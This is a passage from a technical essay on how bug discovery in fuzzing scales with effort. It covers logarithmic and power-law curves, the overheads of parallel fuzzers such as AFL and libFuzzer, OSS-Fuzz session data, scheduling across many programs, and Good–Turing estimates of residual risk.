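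| 2 | 141 | 141 |
| 4 | 182 | 200 |
| 16 | 264 | 400 |
| 256 | 428 | 1,600 |
| 1,048,576 | 920 | 102,400 |

Each further bug takes more effort to find on both curves. The 1,000th bug takes ten times as much effort as the 100th on the square-root curve, and about four million times as much on the logarithmic curve. Over two doublings, however, the curves differ by only 10%.

This heavier tail is a power law in the usual sense, because when bugs are ranked from easiest to hardest to find, their detection probabilities fall as the rank to the power −1/b. With b = 0.5, the tenth bug is 1/100 as likely to be found as the first, and the hundredth is 1/10,000 as likely. Under the even logarithmic spread with one bug per halving, the tenth bug is 1/512 as likely as the first, and the hundredth is so unlikely that no search would ever find it. Böhme and Falk's claim that a power law produces logarithmic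 growth is correct for the spread they simulated but doesn't hold for this one. The 2022 formula in the previous section, in which the rate of discovery falls as time to the power −0.8, corresponds to b = 0.2.

The structure of the code could lead to either spread. Suppose bugs lie behind checks that each require one particular byte, as in the "HI!" program. A blackbox fuzzer that guesses at random passes such a check once in 256 tries, so each additional check halves the chance of finding a bug eight times. If about as many bugs lie behind two checks as behind one, and as many again behind three, the spread is roughly even. If each additional check has 16 times as many bugs behind it as the one before, b is 0.5. Programs branch, so more code lies behind several checks than behind one. But much of it is code that few inputs of any kind can reach, and nobody knows how many bugs it contains.

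Any program has a finite number of bugs, so neither kind of growth can continue forever. Both formulas describe the long middle of a search, after the easiest bugs have been found and before the last ones are.

### What real bugs look like

The most direct evidence comes from the fuzzing data behind the constant in that 2022 formula. The data came from the Basic Fuzzing Framework (BFF), a blackbox fuzzer from the security organisation CERT that flips bits in valid files. Because BFF is blackbox, the share of runs in which a bug causes a crash is a fair estimate of the bug's detection probability. BFF found bugs in nine Linux programs that process video, audio, images or documents, including more than 20 distinct bugs in each of six programs. In all six, a few bugs caused a large share of the crashes, and most bugs caused only a few crashes each.

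The experimenters fitted a power law by rank to each of the six programs. The probability fell as the rank to the power −2.21 for ffmpeg, a video program, and −3.53 for jpegtran, which transforms JPEG images. These exponents give b values of about 0.45 and 0.28. Doubling the effort would then raise total finds by 37% for ffmpeg and 22% for jpegtran, however many bugs the fuzzer had already found. In a long search, the logarithm would give a much smaller percentage increase.

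The fit is too weak to confirm the model. For each program, the experimenters chose the exponent that made a simulated campaign find as many distinct bugs as the real one. The end of the predicted curve therefore had to match, so only the earlier part could test the model. That part matched well for five of the six programs. The experimenters did not test whether a different spread, such as Böhme and Falk's, would have matched just as well. They also could not rank the bugs properly, because the ranking should include the bugs that BFF missed.

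Research on software reliability found the logarithmic pattern much earlier and by a different route. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, began with the puzzle of why large systems become reliable so slowly. In practice, when developers fix every bug that testing exposes, the chance that the next test fails falls only as k/t, where t is the number of tests so far and k is a constant. The chance that a single bug survives t random tests falls exponentially, as e^(−pt). Because of the slower k/t decline, a team has to test for at least 10,000 hours to reach an average of 10,000 hours between failures.

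Adding up the failures over time gives a total number of bugs that grows with the logarithm of t. The hundredth machine in the simulation added 45/100 of a bug by the same rule. Brady and colleagues calculated which mixture of bugs would produce this growth, and found that it has the same number of bugs in each halving of the failure rate. Böhme and Falk simulated this distribution two decades later.

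Brady and colleagues go further and argue that the failure rate of a large system must follow k/t over a wide range of t, whatever its bugs are like. Their argument establishes only an upper limit. After t tests, a single bug contributes most to the failure rate, about 0.37/t, if its detection probability is 1/t. A program that started with N bugs can therefore never have a failure rate above 0.37 × N/t. Showing that the rate stays close to k/t requires an assumption about how the bugs' detection probabilities vary. The failure rate from the 50 equally likely bugs, for example, reaches the limit at one moment and then falls far below it.

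They cite Adams's 1984 review of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. By their account, his data show two regimes. Among the bugs that cause failures most often, the number of bugs per unit of failure rate is proportional to the rate to the power −1.5, which corresponds to b = 0.5. Among the less frequent ones, it is proportional to the rate to the power −1, which is the even logarithmic spread. If that is right, the number of bugs found would grow first with the square root of effort and later with its logarithm, so extrapolating from the early part of a search would greatly overestimate later finds.

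How quickly returns fall off depends on how one reads Adams's tables. Brady and colleagues take the values as counts per equal step on a logarithmic scale, but they say that Adams took them as counts per unit of failure rate. On Adams's reading, each successive halving of the failure rate would contain fewer bugs, and returns would fall off faster than logarithmic growth implies. The data also describe failures that customers met in normal use of products IBM had already tested, and hostile or random inputs may trigger a different mix of bugs.

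Because the finds rise in a straight line on their curves, Böhme and Falk infer that the bugs must have the spread that produces such a line. The inference is reasonable for the range they measured, but it isn't independent evidence for the first law. It also shares the main limitation of the vulnerability counts, which include at most one bug per program.

None of these studies can show how many bugs are far too rare for its own search to find. After a million inputs, a fuzzer has almost certainly not hit a bug with a detection probability of one in a billion. The bugs it has hit exactly once give a hint about these rarer ones. Gnedin and colleagues show that with the heavier tail, bugs hit exactly once settle at a share b of all the bugs found, which would be about 45% for ffmpeg. With the even logarithmic spread, their number stays constant while the total grows, so their share shrinks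 towards zero. In the simulation, they would make up 45 of the 339 bugs found with 1,024 machines, and 45 of the 651 found with a million. Later methods for forecasting a campaign use the same counts.

### When detection probabilities change

The model is exact only for blackbox fuzzers, because a greybox fuzzer changes its chances of finding each bug whenever it saves an input. Böhme calls this adaptive bias.

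In the "HI!" program, saving an input that begins with H raises the chance that a new input will be "HI!" from one in 16.8 million to about one in 65,000, and saving "HI" raises it to one in 256. Suppose for simplicity that the fuzzer always works on its newest seed and gets the next character right once in 256 tries. It then needs 768 inputs on average instead of 16.8 million.

Returns can also increase for a while when a bug requires several steps, because later inputs can add more to the chance of finding it than earlier ones. This simplified fuzzer has a 0.7% chance of having found the bug after 96 inputs, 4% after 192 and 19% after 384, so the first doubling multiplies the chance by about six and the second by almost five. Doubling a blackbox fuzzer's inputs can at most double its chance of finding a bug. A saved input that opens up a new part of the program can also make returns increase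 for many bugs at once.

Growth in the corpus can also lower a bug's detection probability. If only one seed leads to a bug and the fuzzer chooses evenly among 100 seeds, it picks that seed 1% of the time. With 10,000 seeds, this falls to 0.01%. Real fuzzers pick some seeds more often than others, so the actual drop depends on how often they pick the one that leads to the bug.

Böhme checked whether statistical methods that ignore these changes still work for AFL. He fuzzed six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates became more accurate as the campaigns went on. Treating the probabilities as fixed therefore seems to be a usable approximation for long AFL campaigns, though six programs are a small sample.

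Böhme and Falk derive their results only for blackbox fuzzers. They extend them to libFuzzer and AFL on the grounds that the measured S-curves closely resemble the calculated ones. This resemblance is weak evidence that detection probabilities stayed fixed. The three-step bug's curve is also S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of effort, though steeper, and data from only 20 runs per program could fit either curve.

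The straight line depends less on fixed probabilities than the S-curves do. The argument from classes of bugs needs only curves of similar shape, with steep parts evenly spaced along the logarithmic axis. If a greybox fuzzer finds some bugs after a thousand inputs, about as many more by two thousand, and as many again by four thousand, its discovery curve is logarithmic, even though the chance of finding each bug changed along the way.

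## What is lost when many machines search at once

In the 2020 laws, a seed saved on one machine is instantly available to all the others. Real fuzzers take time to pass seeds to each other, and until a seed arrives they may repeat work another fuzzer has already done. Fuzzers on the same computer also compete for its operating system, memory and disk.

### Separate and shared corpora

Böhme and Falk ran a preliminary test with up to 32 fuzzers at once, counting covered branches rather than bugs. They compared blackbox fuzzers, greybox fuzzers each with its own corpus, and greybox fuzzers sharing one corpus. With separate corpora, 32 greybox fuzzers scaled little better than 32 blackbox fuzzers, and each doubling of the number of fuzzers added far fewer branches than it did with a shared corpus. They do not name the program they tested or give the number of repetitions, so only the broad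 pattern is usable.

The "HI!" program shows why separate corpora do so badly. Take the simplified fuzzer from the previous section, which gets the next character right once in 256 tries. Suppose there are 768 inputs to spend in total:

| How the inputs are spent | Chance of producing "HI!" |
|---|---|
| One greybox fuzzer | 58% |
| 32 greybox fuzzers, one shared corpus | 55% |
| 32 greybox fuzzers, separate corpora | 0.4% |
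| 32 blackbox fuzzers | 0.005% |

With separate corpora, each fuzzer has only 24 tries to get all three characters, and when one fuzzer finds an H, it doesn't help the other 31. Fuzzers that share a corpus still waste a few tries, because two of them sometimes find the same character at the same moment.

The previous section's formula for independent inputs also applies to separate greybox campaigns, with each campaign counted as one input. However well each fuzzer searches, adding more only raises the chance that one of them happens to find a bug.

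### Why 512 machines for a minute are not one machine for 512 minutes

A greybox fuzzer reaches deep code through a chain of inputs, each mutated from the one before. Many machines can search together for the next input, but they can't start until they have the previous one.

Suppose a bug lies at the end of a chain of ten steps, and one machine needs 1,000 seconds on average to find each next input. With M machines the search takes 1,000/M seconds per step. Suppose also that running the new input, saving it and getting it to the other machines takes at least five seconds. The whole chain then takes 10 × (1,000/M + 5) seconds, except on a single machine, which has nothing to exchange:

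| Machines | Average time for the chain | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 seconds | 1 |
| 10 | 1,050 seconds | 9.5 |
| 100 | 150 seconds | 67 |
| 512 | 70 seconds | 144 |
| 10,000 | 51 seconds | 196 |

Adding machines cannot bring the search time below 50 seconds. A search that runs for one minute on 512 machines will usually run out of time, although a single machine given the same total of 512 minutes has three times as long as it needs on average.

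The five-second figure is invented, and none of the studies in this section measured such a floor. A delay of 50 seconds hardly matters in a 24-hour campaign. It matters most when a very large number of machines search for a very short time, as in the one-minute and 20-second budgets that Böhme and Falk derived from six-hour runs. Machines can also work on many chains at once, so a large program with many unexplored branches gives more of them useful work. Bugs that take one or two steps to reach should appear almost as early as the second law predicts, while bugs at the end of long chains should appear later than it predicts.

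### Competition inside one computer

AFL's parallel mode runs one main instance and any number of secondary instances, each with its own folder of saved inputs. Every so often, an instance checks the other folders, runs any inputs it has not seen and copies those that reach code it has not reached before. *Facilitating Parallel Fuzzing with mutually-exclusive Task Distribution* (2021) notes that most fuzzers with a parallel mode follow AFL, either exchanging saved inputs periodically or sharing one queue, and that none synchronised more finely.

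Exchanging saved inputs takes more computing time as instances are added. When one of 120 instances saves an input, the other 119 may each run it again, although its coverage is already known. In the experiments for *Corpus Distillation for Effective Fuzzing* (2019), synchronisation accounted for almost two-thirds of the operations that wrote to the fuzzing queue.

Xu, Kashyap and colleagues (2017), in *Designing New Operating Primitives to Improve Fuzzing Performance*, measured the combined cost on a computer with 120 processor cores. They ran AFL on libjpeg, an image library, with one instance per core. The total number of inputs per second stopped rising at 15 cores, began to fall at 30 and had collapsed by 120. They attribute a slowdown of about 24 times to three causes whose effects multiply:

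- AFL copies the target process for every input, using a system call named fork. The copies compete for the same parts of the operating system, which slowed fuzzing sixfold.
- AFL constantly opens and closes small files, which cost another factor of two.
- Exchanging seeds cost a further factor of two.

On his blog, gamozolabs, Falk reports similar limits from his own work. He often sees AFL stop scaling at 20 to 30 cores on medium-sized programs and at five to ten on small ones. On a 96-core computer, AFL runs 40,000 to 50,000 inputs per second, only two to five times as many as on a single core.

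Falk expects libFuzzer to scale much better because it calls the code under test inside one process and doesn't need to fork. Xu and colleagues found this only partly true. On four of the six libraries they tested with libFuzzer, removing the remaining bottlenecks gained only 10–30% at 120 cores. But on libpng and BoringSSL, a cryptography library, the instances rarely found anything new and kept searching the shared folder for each other's inputs, which slowed them more than a hundredfold.

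To remove these bottlenecks, Xu and colleagues changed the operating system and the fuzzers. A new system call returns the target to a saved state instead of copying it. Test files stay in memory and move to disk later. Instances also share a log of each new input and its coverage, so other instances don't need to rerun it. On libpng, AFL had spent up to 90% of its time on synchronisation, and the log reduced this to about 8%.

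With all three changes, AFL ran 6.1 to 28.9 times as many inputs per second at 120 cores, depending on the library. At 30 cores, which the paper describes as more typical of data centres, the gain was at most 7.7 times. LibFuzzer's gains ranged from 1.1 to 735.7 times. The largest gains are mainly due to how badly the unmodified fuzzers had stalled.

The same problem can appear with only eight cores. *Lucid Dreams I* (h0mbre, 2025) describes a home-made fuzzer that scaled badly on eight cores when it restored the target's memory through the operating system after each input. Restoring only the changed memory, without calling the operating system, brought the speed-up close to the number of cores.

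Much of this loss comes from many fuzzers sharing one operating system. Spreading them over many small computers should avoid a good part of it, but the fuzzers then have to share seeds over a network. Leaving some cores idle can also help, and Böhme and Falk left a fifth of theirs unused to avoid interference. *UniFuzz* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that in some cases 128 busy cores did worse than 64 busy cores with another 64 idle.

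### Dividing the search

Even when fuzzers share seeds quickly, several may work on the same seed. AFL begins with a fixed series of changes to a seed, so two instances that apply them to the same seed produce identical inputs. Random changes rarely produce identical inputs, but the inputs may still run the same code.

*EnFuzz* (2018) shows that a fuzzer that performs well alone does not necessarily perform well in a group. Two improved versions of AFL beat the original on many programs when each ran as a single instance, but when each ran as four instances on four cores, the original covered more paths on almost all the programs. A mixture of different fuzzers did better than AFL's parallel mode when the fuzzers exchanged seeds, but worse when they did not.

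PAFL, another parallel fuzzer, divides AFL's coverage map into regions and gives one to each instance. Its instances also share statistics, such as how often inputs have taken each path. The division stays fixed once fuzzing starts, so one instance may have little left to find while another has too much to do. Zhou and colleagues, who built a competing system, tested PAFL on 12 programs. On almost all of them, it found fewer paths than a single AFL instance with the same total computing time. However, PAFL's code was not public, so they tested their own reimplementation.

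In that system, UniFuzz (later renamed UltraFuzz), each free fuzzer requests a task from a central scheduler and receives one seed and the number of times to mutate it. New seeds go into a database, and when too many arrive, some machines switch from fuzzing to removing duplicates. In the largest test, with 128 core-hours per program, the fuzzing machines spent only 0.4% of their time on anything other than fuzzing. This figure excludes the machines that ran the scheduler and the database.

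With the same computing time, UniFuzz found on average 9% more paths than one AFL instance at four core-hours and 28% more at 128. Zhou and colleagues call this "super-linear" acceleration and suggest that it may cast doubt on the 2020 laws. Even a perfectly coordinated group of machines should only match one machine running for the same total time, so a better result needs an explanation.

Their explanation is that running in parallel changes how AFL divides its effort among seeds. AFL doubles the number of mutations for a seed that leads to a new path. If two instances find the same path at about the same time, both double their effort, whereas a single instance would do so only once. On readelf, which displays the contents of executable files, UniFuzz doubled its effort 1,501 times and AFL 544 times. A single machine could divide its effort the same way, so the gain does not show that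 machines are more effective together than separately.

The results for one AFL instance are a better challenge to the first law. On freetype, a font library, successive doublings of time from four hours to 128 added 248, 484, 903, 2,084 and 1,787 paths. Under the law, gains per doubling can only stay level or shrink, but here they mostly grew. The numbers are averages of only three runs on one program, though the results for libxml2 had also risen faster than expected in the 2020 data.

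A more recent system, *DynamiQ* (Yan, Murray and colleagues, 2025), divides the program's functions among the fuzzers. It is built on LibAFL, a toolkit whose fuzzers exchange seeds through shared memory instead of files. Every two hours, it reassigns the functions, taking account of how much code remains uncovered, where coverage has recently grown and which functions call each other. Each fuzzer can still run the whole program, but it keeps only inputs that reach something new in its own functions.

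In tests on 18 programs, each repeated ten times for 24 hours on five cores, DynamiQ covered 8.8% more branches on average than plain LibAFL with the same cores. It was still ahead on 16 of the 18 programs after equal numbers of inputs, so the gain did not come only from running faster. Assigning functions at random covered 8.9% fewer branches than DynamiQ's method of dividing them, about as few as LibAFL covered without any division.

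### From more inputs to more bugs

Most of the large speed-ups above are in inputs per second. Xu and colleagues measured only this, because their tests lasted five minutes each and they considered coverage and bug counts unreliable in short laboratory tests. Even their best result for AFL, 28.9 times as many inputs, is slightly less than five doublings. On a logarithmic curve with the rate in the 2020 data, that would yield about five more vulnerabilities across all 25 programs in the Fuzzer Test Suite.

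More inputs also help only if their quality stays the same. h0mbre first ran 88 million mostly malformed inputs against parts of the Linux kernel in 22 hours and reached 16,917 edges. After changes to the mutation methods, a 14-hour run reached 17,740 edges with 2.8 million inputs, about a thirtieth as many. Each was a single run, and h0mbre does not regard the comparison as a proper experiment.

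Crash counts can also mislead. With 128 core-hours per program, UniFuzz reported 689 "unique" crashes in libcxx, a C++ library, compared with 80 for a single AFL instance. Zhou and colleagues examined UniFuzz's crashes and listed seven vulnerabilities in libcxx. They listed only one in pdftotext, which extracts text from PDF files, from 453 unique crashes. They found 16 vulnerabilities in all but do not say how many AFL also found, so UniFuzz's advantage in actual bugs is unknown.

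Yan and colleagues compared how many distinct bugs parallel fuzzers found in equal computing time. DynamiQ found eight within 24 hours, while five others each found three to five. With so few bugs, a different choice of programs could easily change the ratio. The researchers also kept the number of cores at five, so the comparison measures the effect of better coordination in a small group, not the effect of adding machines.

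## Returns over years of continuous fuzzing, and how to forecast them

The discovery curves so far describe programs that stay the same while a fuzzer searches them, but real projects change. By default, OSS-Fuzz builds and fuzzes the latest version of each project once a day. The project's developers fix the bugs it reports and write new code that contains other bugs, so new bugs keep replacing the fixed ones.

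### Eight years of daily sessions

Shirai and colleagues followed 878 OSS-Fuzz projects through about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions between March 2017 and January 2025. They kept only projects with at least 365 coverage reports, or roughly a year of daily fuzzing. For each session number, they calculated the share of projects in which that session found a bug, ignoring reports that developers never marked as fixed:

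| Session | Projects in which it found a bug |
|---|---|
| 1st | 36% |
| 2nd | 20% |
| 26th | 4.9% |
| Later sessions, up to the 2,263rd (median) | 2.19% |

Diminishing returns would produce this early drop. Many projects join OSS-Fuzz with years of accumulated bugs, and fuzzing finds the easiest ones almost at once.

After the first month, however, the rate hardly fell. It stayed near 2.19%, so a project fuzzed daily still had about eight sessions a year that found something. If the programs had stayed the same and cumulative finds had followed a logarithmic curve, the rate would have fallen in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of sessions so far. It would have dropped from 4.9% at the 26th session to about 0.5% by the 260th and 0.06% by the 2,260th.

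New code is the most obvious explanation for this steady rate, but other changes may have contributed. Over the eight years, maintainers added harnesses and Google changed its fuzzers. The mix of projects also changed, because only those that joined early had reached their 2,000th session by 2025. Counting sessions measures days rather than machine time, because OSS-Fuzz does not publish how many processor hours each session used.

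### Bugs from new code

Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhu and colleagues, who found that recent code changes had introduced 77% of about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs. ClusterFuzz dates a bug by rerunning the crashing input on older versions of the program, using binary search to narrow down the change after which the crash appears. The crash may be newer than the mistake that causes it, so a bug counts as new even if a recent change only made an old mistake reachable.

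Coverage also points to code changes. Shirai and colleagues compared each project's coverage before and after a session:

| Coverage after the session | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| Unchanged | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Lower | 27.9% | 18.4% |

A fuzzer that keeps its corpus should not normally lose coverage on an unchanged program. A drop therefore probably means developers have rewritten or added code that the saved inputs do not yet reach. The table covers only the 5,465 of 49,470 bug reports that Shirai and colleagues could match to a coverage report for exactly the same version.

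They also report that coverage keeps growing, roughly linearly rather than logarithmically. The median coverage across all projects rose with the session number (rank correlation 0.962), most steeply in the first 200 sessions. But the median correlation within individual projects was only 0.006, so coverage in a typical project showed no consistent trend. The median across projects may have risen partly because only projects that had been in OSS-Fuzz long enough counted at the higher session numbers. In mbedtls, a cryptography library, coverage fell as sessions went on (correlation −0.99), because the fuzzers executed about the same number of lines throughout while the codebase grew.

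### How long bugs stay hidden

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) covers reports on 23,907 bugs in 316 projects from May 2016 to October 2020. The median time between a bug being introduced and being detected was five days. The median was 0.6 days for bugs that crash a program so often that they block further fuzzing, and 32 days for bugs that make a program hang.

Ding and Le Goues describe the detection times as exponentially distributed, but the differences between types of bug make this unlikely. Detection times would follow an exponential distribution if all bugs were equally hard to find, and with a median of five days, only about one bug in a million would remain undetected after 100 days. A mixture of easy and hard bugs has a much longer tail. Ding and Le Goues also report a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁸ for their test of fit, which would normally count as evidence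 against an exponential distribution.

Other data suggest that the tail is long. Keller and colleagues found that the median OSS-Fuzz bug survived 324 days from introduction to fix, although developers typically needed only about two days once they knew of it. The gap between 324 days and five is too large to be chance, and may arise because the studies date a bug's introduction differently. Ding and Le Goues used the latest date in the range that ClusterFuzz identified. Neither figure includes bugs that OSS-Fuzz has yet to find.

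Ding and Le Goues also found that in many of the projects with more than 200 bugs, discoveries came in sudden bursts after long quiet stretches. A large code change or a saved input that opens up a new part of the program can cause a burst. ClusterFuzz may then amplify the burst, because it gives more hardware to harnesses that are gaining coverage. A quiet month is therefore weak evidence that a project has run out of bugs.

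### When to add sessions

If new code brings new bugs, it makes sense to fuzz harder just after a risky change. Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *Raise or Check?*, tested this idea on 15 C and C++ projects with 968 known vulnerabilities. They trained models to predict the days on which developers had introduced a vulnerability, which were 347 of 15,210 project-days. The most useful predictor was the share of newly changed lines that the fuzzers had executed. The best model identified about two thirds of these days, but about 94% of its alarms were false.

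They then simulated five rules for how many extra sessions to run after each alarm:

| Rule for the number of extra sessions | Sessions used | Vulnerabilities found | Sessions per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the number of changed lines | 11,084 | 121 | 91.60 |
| Median number that past vulnerabilities needed | 35,925 | 209 | 171.89 |
| Regression on all the model's data | 18,861 | 107 | 176.27 |
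| The median, scaled by the size of the change | 38,334 | 213 | 179.97 |
| Random number between the first and third quartiles of past needs | 188,985 | 278 | 679.80 |

The rule that ran the fewest sessions uses a straight line fitted to vulnerabilities in other projects to predict how many sessions fuzzing will need from the number of lines changed that day. Its forecasts were low, so it ran few sessions and missed most of the vulnerabilities. The random rule, which draws a number of sessions at random between the quartiles, found the most vulnerabilities but used the most sessions per vulnerability. After each alarm it ran, on average, more than five times as many sessions as the median rule, because its draws average out at the midpoint between the quartiles, which is far above the median when some vulnerabilities take very long to find.

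These results also show diminishing returns. The random rule used 17 times as many sessions as the rule that used the fewest, and found 2.3 times as many vulnerabilities. Compared with the median rule, it used about 2,200 extra sessions for each additional vulnerability. The rule with the fewest sessions therefore used so few partly because it stopped early. Kato and colleagues would have to compare the rules at equal numbers of sessions to show that it also chooses better. Only the comparison with the more elaborate regression is clear-cut, because that rule used more sessions and found fewer vulnerabilities.

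Kato and colleagues simulated the extra sessions without running a fuzzer. They assumed, for example, that if OSS-Fuzz had found a vulnerability 40 days after its introduction, 40 extra sessions would have found it immediately and 39 would have found nothing. OSS-Fuzz had already found all 968 vulnerabilities in its normal operation, so the extra sessions could only find them sooner. They could gain almost nothing on the 16% that OSS-Fuzz had found on the day they were introduced.

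### One target or many

Someone with many machines can also move some of them to other programs. In *Fuzzing at Scale*, Nikolić and Jain (2024) distinguish deep fuzzing, which concentrates the machines on one program or a few, from wide fuzzing, which spreads them over many. They argue that wide fuzzing takes much less machine time per bug, because fuzzing a program finds fewer new bugs the longer it continues.

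The logarithmic curve shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that on each of many similar programs, every doubling of effort beyond the first machine-day finds one new bug. With 1,024 machine-days to spend, the results are:

| Programs | Machine-days on each | Bugs found after the first machine-day, all programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 32 | 32 | 160 |
| 256 | 4 | 512 |

A single program gets ten doublings, while 32 programs get five each. The table leaves out what the first machine-day finds on each program. Including it would favour spreading even more.

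The advantage of spreading depends on having many comparable programs that nobody has searched much. Suppose instead that each of the 32 programs has already had 1,024 machine-days of fuzzing. Spending another 32 machine-days on each adds about 0.04 bugs per program, or 1.4 in all, while spending all 1,024 additional machine-days on one program adds one bug. Spreading is still slightly better, but each new program also needs a harness, which people usually have to write. Someone who must secure a particular browser can't search other programs instead, whether the searchers are fuzzers or copies of an AI model.

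Programs also differ in how much fuzzing can still find in them, so dividing fuzzing time equally is rarely best. Nikolić and Jain built a scheduler called Boian, which pauses and resumes fuzzers every tenth of a second. It resumes either the fuzzer whose program has recently gained the most coverage for the time spent on it or one chosen at random. The share of random choices rises from 1% to as much as 75%, because past gains predict future gains less well once the easy branches have been covered.

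Nikolić and Jain tested the scheduler Boian on 1,000 randomly chosen Ubuntu programs, using 30 processor cores and an average of 15 minutes per program. Boian gave some programs two minutes and others almost two and a half hours. In total, it covered 29% more code than a scheduler that gave every program the same time. On 345 programs from OSS-Fuzz, with an average of an hour each, the gain was 10%. Replacing the fuzzer AFL with the better AFL++ raised total coverage by 14% on the Ubuntu programs and 11% on the OSS-Fuzz programs. Nikolić and Jain ran each experiment only once, but they argue that averaging over so many programs reduces the effect of chance.

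A higher total can hide losses on individual programs. An earlier version of the scheduler, which nearly always favoured the programs with the best record, covered 15% more code in total on the Ubuntu programs than equal shares did, but it did worse on far more programs than it did better on. That would suit someone who wants as many bugs as possible, whichever programs they are in, but not a Linux distributor who wants every package to meet a minimum standard. Boian beat equal shares on both measures, though it did better on only slightly more programs than it did worse on.

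Nikolić and Jain then used Boian to look for bugs in their full set of about 5,000 Ubuntu programs. They ran two fuzzers for three days each, or roughly 25 minutes per program and fuzzer, and report 4,908 bugs in 675 programs. They counted every distinct crash trace as a bug, including several hundred signals that do not point to a memory error, so the number of separate coding mistakes is probably well below 4,908. The count was still rising when they stopped. They did not search OSS-Fuzz programs because they thought they were highly unlikely to find a new bug within a few days after Google's years of fuzzing.

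### The chance that the next input finds something new

To divide machines well between programs, one needs to know how close each search is to finding nothing new. Böhme illustrates the problem with a week-long AFL campaign on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. After 12 hours, AFL's display showed that it had last found a new path (a new pattern of branches through the program) 18 minutes earlier. After 24 hours, the figure was 31 seconds. The search had become about nine times slower, but the display made it look as if it were speeding up.

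Böhme's solution is an estimate named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It needs only two numbers, the number of inputs so far (n) and the number of paths that exactly one input has taken (f₁):

chance that the next input takes a new path ≈ f₁ / n

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance of a new path | 7.0 in a million | 0.76 in a million |
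| Inputs per new path | 142,000 | 1.3 million |
| Time per new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |

We can see why this works by imagining that any one input from the first 12 hours had come last. It would have discovered a new path only if no other input had taken that path, which is true of 447 of the 63.6 million inputs. If the fuzzer keeps generating inputs in the same way, the next one has about the same chance of discovering a new path.

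The detection probabilities lead to the same result. The expected number of paths taken exactly once is the sum of n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) over all paths. Dividing by n gives the earlier formula for the expected number of new finds from the nth input. For large n, the expected number for the next input is nearly the same. The estimate doesn't require knowing the individual probabilities or how many paths exist.

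When the fuzzer has found no bugs, the estimated chance of a new path is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an undiscovered vulnerability, which Böhme calls the residual risk. The limit holds because he treats a path that ends in a crash as different from one that doesn't, so a first crash would count as a new path.

A program with a low residual risk per input can still be unsafe. Böhme gives the example of a client who wants this risk to be at most one in 100 million. At OSS-Fuzz's 2017 rate of 10 trillion inputs a day, a bug with that detection probability would turn up about 100,000 times a day. The limit also applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and mutations.

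### Forecasting the rest of a campaign

Böhme also borrows a method from ecology for estimating how many paths the fuzzer has still to find. It adds f₂, the number of paths that exactly two inputs have taken:

paths still missing (f₀) ≈ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, and f₂ was 70. The formula gives about 1,427 missing paths, which would make the search 78% complete. After 24 hours, f₂ was 42, and the formula gives 107 missing paths, which would make the search 98% complete. Böhme concludes that the user could reasonably stop there.

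By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths. The 12-hour estimate of 6,371 total paths therefore looks too high. The 24-hour estimate of about 5,200 was definitely too low, because AFL found roughly 300 more paths in the following six days rather than the estimated 107.

The same counts give a forecast for the next m inputs:

new finds ≈ f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n × f₀ + f₁))^m]

The forecast starts at the Good–Turing rate and slows as fewer undiscovered paths remain. Using the counts after 12 hours, it predicts about 370 new paths in the next 12 hours, but AFL found only about 150.

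Forecasts of how many statements the fuzzer would cover in the same program were more accurate. For these, Böhme could replace the estimate of f₀ with the actual number of statements not yet covered. Eight of his 11 forecasts were within one percentage point of the result. For example, coverage was 87.2% after an hour, and the formula correctly predicted 87.6% for the second hour.

The misses are more informative. After ten minutes, the formula predicted that coverage would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it jumped to 83.3%, which Böhme attributes to AFL's feedback. Coverage rose by another nine points between the second hour and the tenth, a period that none of his forecasts spans. The formula could not have predicted this rise after one hour, because its curve can only flatten. Even if coverage had kept rising at the second hour's rate, it would have reached at most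 92% after ten hours, but it reached 96.6%.

Chao and Jost, the ecologists whose method Böhme uses, normally recommend extrapolating to no more than twice the existing sample. For fuzzing, that means forecasting at most one doubling ahead. If the number of bugs found grows logarithmically, with one new bug per doubling, such a forecast covers at most one new bug.

### How feedback distorts the estimates

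The Good–Turing estimate assumes fixed detection probabilities, but a greybox fuzzer's probabilities change as it adds seeds. Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs on the "HI!" program and the last one was the first to begin with "HI". Only one path has been taken exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input finds a new path is one in a million. But if the fuzzer now mutates the new seed, the chance of producing "HI!" is one in 256. The estimate is too low because none of the million inputs it is based on came from that seed.

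Later studies measured this problem and tried to correct it. Shirai and colleagues summarise three of them:

- Böhme and colleagues found that existing methods considerably underestimate the residual risk in greybox fuzzing, and proposed an estimate that comes closer.
- Liyanage and colleagues predicted how fast a greybox fuzzer would gain coverage while allowing for its feedback. Their error was up to ten times smaller than that of existing methods. For the time needed to reach a given coverage, it was 35–77% smaller on average.
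- In separate work, Liyanage and colleagues used species estimates to work out how much of a program's code a fuzzer can reach at all. The usual alternative, analysing the code without running it, tended to give figures that were too high or too low.

Feedback can also make an estimate too high. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, 447 paths had been taken only once after 12 hours, and some of them may have come from seeds that AFL rarely used by then. Those paths would still raise the estimate, even though AFL had become less likely to reach neighbouring paths.

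A second problem, which also affects blackbox fuzzers, is that the counts contain almost no information about bugs much rarer than those already found. Microsoft Research's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* (2014), a two-part blog post by a data scientist who was not speaking for the company, describes a program with two groups of bugs, one far harder to find than the other. In the earlier section's example of ten easy bugs and a hundred very hard ones, each easy bug has had about a thousand hits after a million inputs, and the hard ones probably none. The Good–Turing estimate is then zero, although a hundred bugs remain. The post argues that nobody can forecast a search's results beyond a certain horizon, however long the search has lasted.

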